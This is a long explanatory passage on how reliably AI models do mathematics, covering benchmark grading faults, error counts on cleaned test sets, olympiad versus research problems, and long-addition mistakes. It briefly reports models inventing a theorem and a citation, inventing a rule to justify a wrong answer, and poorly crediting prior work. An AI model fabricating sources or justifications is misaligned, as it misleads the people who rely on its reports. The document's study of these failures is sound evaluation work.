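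A crude marking program can mark a correct answer wrong even when the question and answer key are sound. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, studied results from HELM, a public leaderboard whose marking program takes the last number in a response as the answer. On a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the program accepted "\$7" but rejected "\$7.00". The researchers judged about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions invalid, and about 28 of those had grading faults of this kind.

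Truong and colleagues also used statistics to look for suspicious questions. If a test measures one skill, models that do well overall should tend to do well on each question, so a question that strong models miss and weak models get right may be flawed. Using this method, an expert found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the platinum cleaning had missed. Some answer keys, for example, treat a yearly percentage change as a fixed amount.

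These flaws can change how models rank. Truong and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was third from the bottom on GSM8K before the test was revised and second from the top afterwards, so its original rank did not reflect how well it solves school word problems. Ambiguity can distort other findings too. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun of a test with altered word problems, found that the models' scores dropped far less when the ambiguous questions were removed.

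### What the models got wrong

A model passes a platinum benchmark only if it gets every question right. Vendrow and colleagues estimate a model's reliability frontier as the hardest benchmark it passes. Their six mathematics sets run from single-operation (SingleOp) and single-equation (SingleEq) problems, through multi-step arithmetic (MultiArith), to SVAMP, GSM8K and the high-school questions. The table gives the number of errors for eight of the models they tested in January 2025, with the number of questions in brackets.

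| Model | SingleOp (150) | SingleEq (100) | MultiArith (171) | SVAMP (273) | GSM8K (274) | High school (268) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (high effort) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-4o (November) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
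| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Mistral Small | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 19 | 62 |

Of the 24 models and settings in the full results, 19 passed SingleOp, 16 passed MultiArith and two passed SVAMP. None passed GSM8K or the high-school set. People had checked every failure, so the models were making real mistakes on problems for schoolchildren when developers were already testing them on graduate-level science.

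The pass mark is a crude measure, though, and error counts are a better guide. DeepSeek-R1 made five errors on the 1,236 questions and GPT-4o made 33, yet R1's reliability frontier is below GPT-4o's because of its one error on MultiArith.

The sets are also small, as Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge. A model with a true error rate of 1% has a 37% chance of answering all 100 questions on a test correctly. A perfect score on the 273 SVAMP questions is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate as high as about 1.1%. Vendrow and colleagues would like to measure models as engineers measure the uptime of software, where a common goal is 99.999%. Showing that a model is that accurate would take about 300,000 questions answered without an error. The best score on cleaned GSM8K was 273 out of 274, or 99.6%.

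Cleaned tests of any size also let researchers look for patterns in a model's errors, because every recorded error is real. An overall score of 98% or 99% doesn't show these patterns. In one problem, a school needs enough six-seat buses for 67 classrooms of 66 students. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that $4{,}422 \div 6 = 737$, then added a bus because there can't be a fraction of one, and answered 738. Rounding up is right for 50 guests in four-seat taxis, but 4,422 divides evenly by 6. Vendrow and colleagues generated more problems of this type and found that the mistake was more common when the answer had few divisors. The model made it 20% of the time when the answer was prime.

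### Results from late 2026

The models in that table are long out of date. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google tested 18 newer ones in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). Their 544 elementary tasks include counting objects in a picture, sorting a list and doing simple sums. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model attempted every task six times, without tools.

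The main score is the chance that a model gets all of 16 attempts right, four at each task in a family. If a model succeeds in $c$ of its six attempts at one task, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

For $c = 6$ this is 1, and for $c = 5$ it is $5/15$, or one third. The family's score is the product of the four results. One wrong answer in 24 attempts therefore lowers the score from 100% to 33%, although single-attempt accuracy is still 96%.

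By this measure the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The two right-hand columns below cover only the mathematical and symbolic tasks, at the highest reasoning effort tested and at low effort.

| Model | One attempt, all tasks | 16 of 16, all tasks | 16 of 16, maths and symbols, highest effort | 16 of 16, maths and symbols, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% |
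| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 30.0% | 13.2% |

The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 olympiad in Cline's test, which counted its best attempt at each problem, but only 54.2% on these families. The families also test vision, since more than half of their tasks include an image. Across the 18 main models, an AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception.

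These scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original task only if it had made at least one of five models fail in four tries. They selected the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after this selection, so the researchers did not pick tasks specifically to defeat them. The "Maths and symbols" category is also broad, since only eight of its 40 families test arithmetic or quantitative reasoning. The others involve tasks such as reversing strings or following formatting rules.

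Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do elementary tasks and fail because they use it inconsistently. They base this on the top models solving nearly every family at least once. But a family counts as solved after one success in 16 attempts, even if the model never solves one of the family's four tasks. Inconsistency explains few of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures. On individual tasks, it had a 97.9% chance of at least one success in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of four successes, so nearly all its failures were on the roughly 2% of tasks that it hardly ever solved. Across all the models, persistent failures and occasional slips each accounted for roughly half of the lost score.

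When a strong model fails a task every time, the answer key may be wrong. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the answers marked wrong as possibly correct or defensible.

### Saturation, calculators and human error

Critics of everyday-level tests object that they saturate at once. The evidence largely supports this when the purpose is to rank the best models. By January 2025, o1 had made only three errors on the six cleaned mathematics sets. Kelly and colleagues wrote their tasks between May and July 2026 to make models fail, but by November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the mathematical and symbolic group. Vendrow and colleagues reply that a platinum benchmark is meant instead to show whether a model is ready to be relied on, and that it stays useful until models stop making errors. Kelly and colleagues add that researchers should keep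 replacing the tasks as expectations rise.

Defenders of everyday-level tests have a better argument when models run at low effort. GPT-6.2 Astra dropped from 98.3% to 57.2% when it did little reasoning before answering, while Gemini 4 Neon's score hardly changed. A company that wants quick, cheap answers to many routine requests may well choose low effort or a small model, and everyday-level tests still separate the good choices from the bad ones for that use.

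Another objection is that a calculator would remove many of the errors. It would help with long addition, and would help some small models with word problems. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) examines 169 GSM8K failures by LLaDA 8B, a small model working from plans written by another model. In 59% of the failures, the plan was right but the arithmetic was wrong. Only 16% came from a bad plan, and most of the rest were correct answers in the wrong format.

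Stronger models show a different balance of errors. In *SAHM* (2026), a test of financial reasoning in Arabic, two native speakers with financial backgrounds reviewed GPT-5's accounting errors. They attributed 20% of the errors to calculation and 70% to misunderstood or confused concepts. In 15% of the errors, GPT-5 had reached the correct answer, then invented a rule that justified switching to a wrong one. A calculator can't prevent that kind of error, and it would not have stopped Claude from ordering the extra bus, since Claude's division was correct. Tools weaken the case for testing bare arithmetic, but the model still has to choose the right calculation.

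People also make mistakes on these tasks quite often. Working without a calculator, the human raters in the study by Kelly and colleagues got 90.8% of the original tasks in the final test right, even though the researchers had kept only tasks that at least three of four raters solved. Twelve of the 18 models had a higher single-attempt accuracy on the full set. It is unreasonable to demand perfection from a model if the alternative is an unaided person.

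Even so, a model that matches a person's error rate is harder to supervise than the person. Kelly and colleagues found that people were most accurate on tasks about pictures and least accurate on mathematics and symbols, while models showed the reverse. Across 19 task categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was $-0.64$. People therefore can't use what they find hard themselves to judge where a model is likely to make mistakes.

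A model that rounds up wrongly makes that mistake for all its users, whereas a clerk with the same habit affects only their own work. Different models also share some weak points. In task families that at least three models failed, an average of 61% of the failures fell on a single task, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had landed on a task at random. Asking a second model to check the first is therefore less of a safeguard than one would expect from their separate error rates.

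## The case that competition results say little about mathematics

Some mathematicians and evaluators distrust competition scores but don't want easier tests. They think the IMO is hard in the wrong way, because its problems are short and have already been solved, while research mathematicians spend months or years on open problems.

### From the olympiad to research

Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made this objection a month after the 2025 olympiad, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. The exam lasts nine hours, while a frontier research problem can take nine years. Riehl quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had an IMO gold medal when he arrived in Cambridge as an undergraduate but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". The mathematician Daniel Litt compared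 the same timescales in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. Litt called an AI gold medal immensely impressive, but said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859 connected with the prime numbers, was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon.

Buzzard's story shows that a gold medal is not enough for research, but not that the two skills are unrelated. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI notes that at least a third of the winners of the Fields Medal, the nearest thing mathematics has to a Nobel Prize, won IMO medals at school. One of the 2026 winners, Jacob Tsimerman, had a perfect IMO score in 2004, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Inferring research success from an olympiad medal is much less reliable than the reverse, because about 300 contestants win IMO medals every year and at most four mathematicians receive the Fields Medal every four years. Tsimerman also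 had 22 years between his perfect score and his Fields Medal to learn and do advanced mathematics.

Riehl also tried models on research questions. The models' arguments tended to be correct on standard topics and subtly wrong on cutting-edge ones. Every model Riehl asked made the same false assumption about how idempotents (operations that have no further effect when repeated) behave in weak infinite-dimensional categories. This is one expert's experience in one field with models from 2025, but unlike the olympiad result, it concerns research directly.

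### Difficulty for people and for models

Burnham argued before the 2025 contest that medals are an unreliable measure of AI, because the score needed for gold depends only on the human contestants' results. Four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and five were needed in the other seven. A model can win gold without having improved if the exam happens to include problems that are hard for people but suit the model.

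What suited the models of 2025 was long calculation, which Burnham calls grinding. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a report that Grok's developer xAI commissioned, gives an example from that year's AIME. Rotate the parabola $y = x^2 - 4$ by 60° anticlockwise about the origin, and find where the old and new curves cross in the lower right quarter of the plane. Models wrote down the equation of the rotated curve, substituted $x^2 - 4$ for $y$, and solved

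$$3x^4 + 2\sqrt3\,x^3 - 25x^2 - 6\sqrt3\,x + 40 = 0.$$

A clever contestant notices that the parabola is symmetrical, so rotating it by 60° has the same effect as reflecting it in the line $y = -\sqrt3\,x$. The crossing point lies on that line, so the contestant only has to solve $x^2 - 4 = -\sqrt3\,x$. A contestant with 12 minutes per question needs shortcuts like this one, but a model that calculates quickly and accurately does not.

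Google DeepMind's AlphaProof did something similar at a much higher level in 2024. Its most impressive result was Problem 6, which almost no contestant solved and which Evan Chen rated 40 on his hardness scale. The problem concerns functions $f$ on the rational numbers for which, whatever $x$ and $y$ may be, at least one of two equations holds:

$$f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y \quad \text{or} \quad f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).$$

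Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that $f(r) + f(-r)$ can take, which is two. A person would prove general facts about $f$, starting with the fact that it never takes the same value twice. Setting $y = x$ in either equation gives $f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x)$. If $f(a) = f(b)$, then setting $x = a$ and $y = b$ turns the first equation into $a + f(a) = f(a) + b$ and the second into $b + f(b) = a + f(b)$, so $a = b$ either way.

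AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly until it had a proof that amounted to a long case analysis. Lean checked the proof, so it is correct, but it resembles none of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide. Burnham thought most mathematicians would consider this approach a dead end for interesting problems.

AlphaProof failed on the two combinatorics problems that year, which did not seem solvable by long, routine work. In one, a snail has to cross a board of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column hides more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top, remembering where the monster was. Three attempts are always enough. On the first, the snail finds the monster in the second row. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, and the snail can reach it by going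 round the monster on the left or the right. The third row has only one monster, so at least one of those routes is clear. If the first monster is at the edge of the board, the snail needs a different method. Burnham gave the problem to OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times, and it never found the solution.

### The problems of 2025

The 2025 IMO problems gave models little chance to show this kind of thinking, as Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

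| Problem | Chen's rating | What it takes for a person | What the Google and OpenAI models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight about a triangle | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | A long grind in geometry | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Doing the obvious thing | Took the human route |
| 4 | 15 | Going through cases | Took the human route |
| 5 | 15 | Doing the obvious thing | Took the human route |
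| 6 | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Did not find the answer |

Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time had a rating of 50. Google had already announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. So the five problems that the models solved were no harder than one a language model had solved before, and the sixth was far harder than any an AI system had solved. The contest had no problems of intermediate difficulty, so it couldn't show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which had solved a problem rated 40.

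Problem 3 was the hardest of the five for people, but it can be solved with routine steps. It concerns functions $f$ from the positive whole numbers to themselves such that $f(a)$ always divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$. Setting $b = a$ shows that $f(a)$ divides $a^a$, and trying prime numbers leads to most of the rest of the solution. Problem 6 asks how few rectangular tiles can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, and a solver who finds that number still has most of the proof to do.

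Problem 1 is the easiest for people and perhaps the most interesting for what it shows about models. It concerns the points $(a, b)$ where $a$ and $b$ are positive whole numbers and $a + b \le n + 1$. These points form a triangle with $n$ points along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of this triangle. If $n$ different lines together pass through all the points, how many of them can be sunny?

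When $n$ is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The three sides contain $3n - 3$ points between them. A line that doesn't run along a side meets them in at most two of those points, so $n$ such lines reach at most $2n$, which is too few. Removing the line along the side, and the points on it, leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leads to the case $n = 3$, which has only six points and can be checked by hand, giving the answer 0, 1 or 3.

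Chen's solution covers the deletion step in one sentence, because a person can see that deleting a side leaves the same problem on a smaller triangle. Both companies' models proved this step with paragraphs of algebra. In coordinates, deleting the line $x = 1$ means replacing $a$ with $a - 1$, then checking that the remaining points satisfy $a + b \le n$ and that the shift leaves the direction of every line unchanged. The proof must do the same for the other two sides. Burnham's explanation is that the models lack spatial intuition and needed more time to work around this.

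This problem also shows a weakness in Burnham's argument. Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, which Burnham had warned is a poor guide to difficulty for models. None of the publicly available models in MathArena's test solved Problem 1, which has a rating of 5, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro earned full marks on Problem 3, rated 25, in two of four attempts. (Riehl wrote that no commercial model in this test produced a complete solution, but Burnham's account is more detailed and gives scores for individual attempts.) The experimental models' success on Problem 1 was therefore new for language models, even though the problem was easy by human standards.

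Burnham did credit the models with reliability. They could submit only one solution to each problem, and all five of their proofs were free of logical gaps. No program can check a proof in ordinary language, so the models had to judge well whether an argument was complete. An OpenAI researcher said that the company's model also recognised that it had no correct answer to Problem 6, which Burnham found plausible. Riehl objected that models often write many solutions and submit the best, as if several students had worked separately and handed in one paper. That makes the comparison with contestants unfair, but a model that works this way still has to recognise the correct proof without help.

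The same skill matters wherever experts can recognise good work but no program can score it. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham recommends copying the olympiad, where judges mark AI work by the standards they already use for people. Law reviews and short-story competitions could do the same.

### Forecasts made before the contest

A few days before the exam, Burnham had published forecasts giving a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would either solve Problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution. Two models then solved five problems, including Problem 3, which met the literal terms of the 5% forecast.

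Burnham defends the forecast on the grounds that Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest on the paper, but this Problem 3 was of medium difficulty. Burnham also found none of the solutions creative. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't entirely excuse the forecast. Burnham had said in advance that solving Problem 3 or 6 would be at least a leap in proof writing, then called the five solutions incremental progress. An evaluator who decides afterwards which problems counted can nearly always find a reason to discount a success. Burnham had also given AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but Google announced a result for Deep Think instead.

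### Tests built from research

Critics of the olympiad have also built alternatives to it. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that IMO problems come from only four subjects (algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory), exclude calculus, and often turn on a single insight. Its 25 problems came up in mathematicians' research and routinely took their authors weeks to solve. Two experts had to solve each problem from scratch before the researchers accepted it. Seven models each tried every problem 100 times, with programming tools and web search. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were right 6% of the time, although models of that generation had near-perfect AIME scores.

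One of the problems is to count certain algebraic structures built from Hahn series, which are infinite sums whose exponents can be any real numbers. An expert estimated that it would take 40 to 50 hours. One model switched to a theory that didn't apply, invented a theorem and a reference to support it, and answered $2^{299}$, which was wrong by orders of magnitude. As in an olympiad problem, the correct solution depends on a key insight, here that each building block corresponds to a cut in the real number line. But the solver must know much more theory to reach that insight than an olympiad problem requires.

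The low scores on *Riemann-bench* did not last. Surge AI, the data company that built the test, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.4% on its leaderboard at the end of October 2026. Older models' scores had also risen, from 2% to 37.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 6% to 27.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Every score on the leaderboard is a multiple of 0.8%, which would fit five runs of 25 problems, but using fewer runs can't explain increases that large. Surge AI must have changed the models' settings, the tools or the problems. If the problems are the same, the original scores made the gap between olympiad and research problems look wider than it was.

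Scores on other research-level tests rose just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems, whose difficulty Epoch AI rates from undergraduate to research level. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

FrontierMath and Riemann-Bench, however, use problems with short, known answers, while *First Proof* asks for proofs. Its organisers, mathematicians who consider contest questions "an artificial domain" that doesn't reflect how researchers work, used ten questions from their own unpublished research. Aletheia, which Google DeepMind built on Deep Think, solved six of them, according to *AI for Mathematics* (2026). Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of a second set of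 ten in June 2026. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) adds that on three problems a model's argument differed from the known one, and that several solutions credited earlier work so badly that they would count as plagiarism if a person had submitted them.

### Open problems

People had already solved every problem in these tests, so the scores didn't show whether models could solve open problems. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. A model solved a well-known open problem in May 2026, and models solved more famous ones in the autumn.

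One open problem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, or matrix. If the rows are $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For an $n \times n$ matrix, the permanent adds up $n!$ products of $n$ entries each, and the determinant subtracts half of those products instead of adding them. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so the determinant can be computed in a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in $n$. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP.

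Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI proofs of the conjecture on 23 November 2026, with versions in Lean. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant $c$. A polynomial such as $n^k$ equals $e^{k \log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$ however large $k$ is. So no polynomial number of steps is enough. Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's models, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported. Litt's "obviously not" was 16 months old.

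Grinding has also become harder to distinguish from creativity. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, but also said that the proof invents a "completely new bizarre code" (messages quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Burnham had dismissed AlphaProof's solution partly because no person would want to read or write it, but the Unique Games proof is just as unappealing to read and contains a new idea.

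Famous successes don't show how often models fail, though. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 significant open problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of \$300, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than \$220,000. Having to write in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary research. For example, a model's 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 1.2 million lines to formalise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI.

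### Whether olympiad success foretold the research results

When models won gold medals at the IMO, hardly anyone took this as a sign of how they would soon do on harder mathematics. In August 2025, a month after the contest, Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, and most other forecasters on the panel predicted a lower score. In January 2026, Litt said in an interview on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* that models' ideas about deep open problems were still almost always nonsense. Four months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts. No system had yet achieved a perfect IMO score.

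Even so, olympiad scores may have contained information that forecasters missed. If so, models with higher olympiad scores should also do better on research problems. Five of the models that Cline tested on the 2026 olympiad also appear on Surge AI's leaderboard.

| Model | 2026 olympiad (out of 42) | Riemann-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 74.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 37.6% |
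| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 10.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 10.4% |

The two tests rank the models in the same order, apart from a tie at the bottom. Five models are too few to measure the relationship precisely, and Cline counted each model's best attempt at each problem. But the agreement is hard to reconcile with the claim that olympiad scores are unrelated to performance on harder mathematics. Medals are much less informative than points, since the four models that scored above the 29 points required for gold range from 10.4% to 74.4% on Riemann-Bench. Even points stop being informative at the top of the scale, where GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect olympiad score but solved none of the 68 Erdős problems.

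The most likely reason for the agreement is that the same training methods improve both skills. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports OpenAI's statement that its 2025 olympiad model used general-purpose techniques and was not built for the IMO. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes research done with an advanced version of Deep Think and notes that similar models had reached gold standard at the olympiad. Google had given the research version further training on theorem proving, so its research ability did not come from skill at olympiad problems alone.

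On this account, the most informative part of the 2025 result was the one Burnham singled out, that the models could write a long proof in ordinary language and judge correctly that it had no gaps. A model working on an open problem needs to do the same when nobody has a solution to compare with. Burnham was right that the five problems themselves revealed little, but underestimated how much that reliability would let models do once they had more training and much more time to work.

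## Do models that solve olympiad problems get simple arithmetic right?

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, showed that leading models of 2025 often made mistakes when they added two long numbers. This is strong evidence against the assumption, common among supporters of competition tests, that a model that can solve olympiad problems can also add. The same assumption is almost certainly right for people, because they learn addition years earlier in school and need it for the harder work.

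### The long-addition test

The researchers drew 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits and put each pair into the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." Six models answered all 10,000 prompts: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. The marking program ignored commas and accepted a response if the correct sum appeared anywhere in it, so formatting faults like those found on HELM can't explain many of the failures.

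The accuracy of every model without code fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most made some mistakes at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. The two main kinds of mistake account for about 18,000 of the 70,000 answers, although half of the sums had more than 50 digits.

None of these models had reached gold-medal standard at an olympiad. But GPT-5 had scored 95% on the 2025 AIME, so the study shows that a model can be excellent at competition problems and unreliable at long addition. Nobody seems to have published results from the same test for the models that got perfect olympiad scores in July 2026.

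### Shifted numbers and missed carries

In a misalignment error, the model adds the two numbers as if one of them had slid sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the second number slides one place to the right, the sum becomes

$$5{,}555{,}550 + 123{,}456 = 5{,}679{,}006.$$

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned when at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum of this kind. A random answer would match about once in 50,000 times.

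The other common mistake is a carrying error in a column that adds up to 9 or 10. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, so carrying the 1 gives 30. A model that misses the carry gives an answer in the twenties. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway gives an answer in the thirties instead of 29.

Carrying errors and misaligned numbers explain 87.9% of the addition errors made by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those made by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those made by GPT-5. Claude mostly made carrying errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) lists carrying errors among the typical mistakes of small models on four-digit multiplication as well.

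Borderline columns are probably hard because a model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The sum 44,444 + 55,555 is 99,999, but if the last digit of either number is raised by 1, the sum becomes 100,000 and every digit changes. The model has to choose the first digit before it has written any of the columns that determine it. A rough estimate is enough to tell whether a column carries when it adds up to 3 or 16, but the model needs the exact total when it adds up to 9 or 10.

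Misalignment is partly connected with how numbers are split into tokens, the pieces of text a model receives. GPT-5's tokens group digits in threes from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78, whereas a person would write 12,345,678, with groups that match thousands and millions. The pieces are all the same size only when the number's length is a multiple of three, and GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate at those lengths. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, they most often shifted one by three digits, the length of a whole token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which receive each digit as a separate token, usually shifted one by a single digit. But models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping in threes can't be the root cause.

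A study of a much smaller model suggests that it sometimes calculates part of the correct answer even when it gives a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave three-digit sums to Gemma 2 2B and trained small programs, called probes, to read digits from the model's internal activity just before it answered. In one set, the model got about half the sums wrong, but the best probes read the correct first digit more than 90% of the time.

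Probes could read the two original numbers at the fifth of the model's 26 layers but could read the answer well only much later, which is evidence that the probes weren't just computing the sum themselves. The researchers concluded only that the model holds partial, noisy information about the right answer and sometimes fails to use it. Other probes predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model's answer would be right. On school word problems, asking the model to redo the steps that a probe had flagged corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and made none of the correct ones wrong.

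### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. It then gets a sum with $n$ borderline columns right with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To see how large $n$ is, take the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column. Ten of them add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so 19% of columns are borderline when no carry comes in from the right. When a carry does come in, the pairs that matter add up to 8 or 9, and there are again 19 of them. A 20-digit sum therefore has 3.8 borderline columns on average, and a 100-digit sum has 19. With $p = 1\%$, the model gets about

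$$0.99^{3.8} \approx 96\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.99^{19} \approx 83\%$$

of these sums right. For three-digit sums the figure is 99.4%.

Testing sums longer than people usually do helps reveal a small error rate. A model with a small error rate would often make no errors on a hundred three-digit sums, and even a perfect score on them is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%.

Bie and colleagues checked the formula on sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, typically about 75 digits long. They left out answers with other kinds of mistake, chose the value of $p$ that matched each model's overall error rate, and counted how many borderline columns the model got right before its first mistake. The results were often close to what independent errors would produce, and closest for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to get the last borderline column wrong.

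This test supports independence within sums of one size, but it doesn't show that $p$ stays the same as sums get longer. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found that the error rate per step rises with length. They gave models ten sums per prompt, without tools. Accuracy fell to 50% at about 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4. A constant error rate would make accuracy decline exponentially, but on all 19 combinations of model and task studied, accuracy stayed high for longer and then dropped more steeply.

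The two studies are compatible if, as sums get longer, each borderline column becomes more likely to go wrong or other mistakes, such as misalignment, become more common. In either case, extrapolating from failures on long numbers would overestimate the error rate on short ones. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had a constant error rate per digit and got half of its 344-digit sums right, it would get about 0.6% of three-digit sums wrong. With the kind of curve that Hou and colleagues found, the rate should be lower.

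### Written working and code

A person adding two 50-digit numbers would write them in columns and work from the right, but the request for "just the answer" discourages a model from doing this. Bie and colleagues reply that none of the several other prompts they tried gave significantly better accuracy. They add that an intelligent system shouldn't depend on the wording when the intent is clear. That answers the objection about wording, but later studies suggest that how much a model reasons before it answers makes a large difference.

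*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer models on basic operations with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The tasks included arithmetic, comparing sizes and converting between formats, and each used both shorter and longer numbers.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |
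| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |

More reasoning raised Gemini 3's score on longer numbers by more than 20 percentage points but lowered it on shorter ones, and it used about 21 times as many tokens per request. The scores may be too low. In the same study, Gemini 3 with minimal reasoning got only 26.4% on a version of GSM8K with changed numbers, so low that the marking program may have failed to read many of its answers. The comparison between Gemini's two settings on longer numbers is more useful than the ranking of the models.

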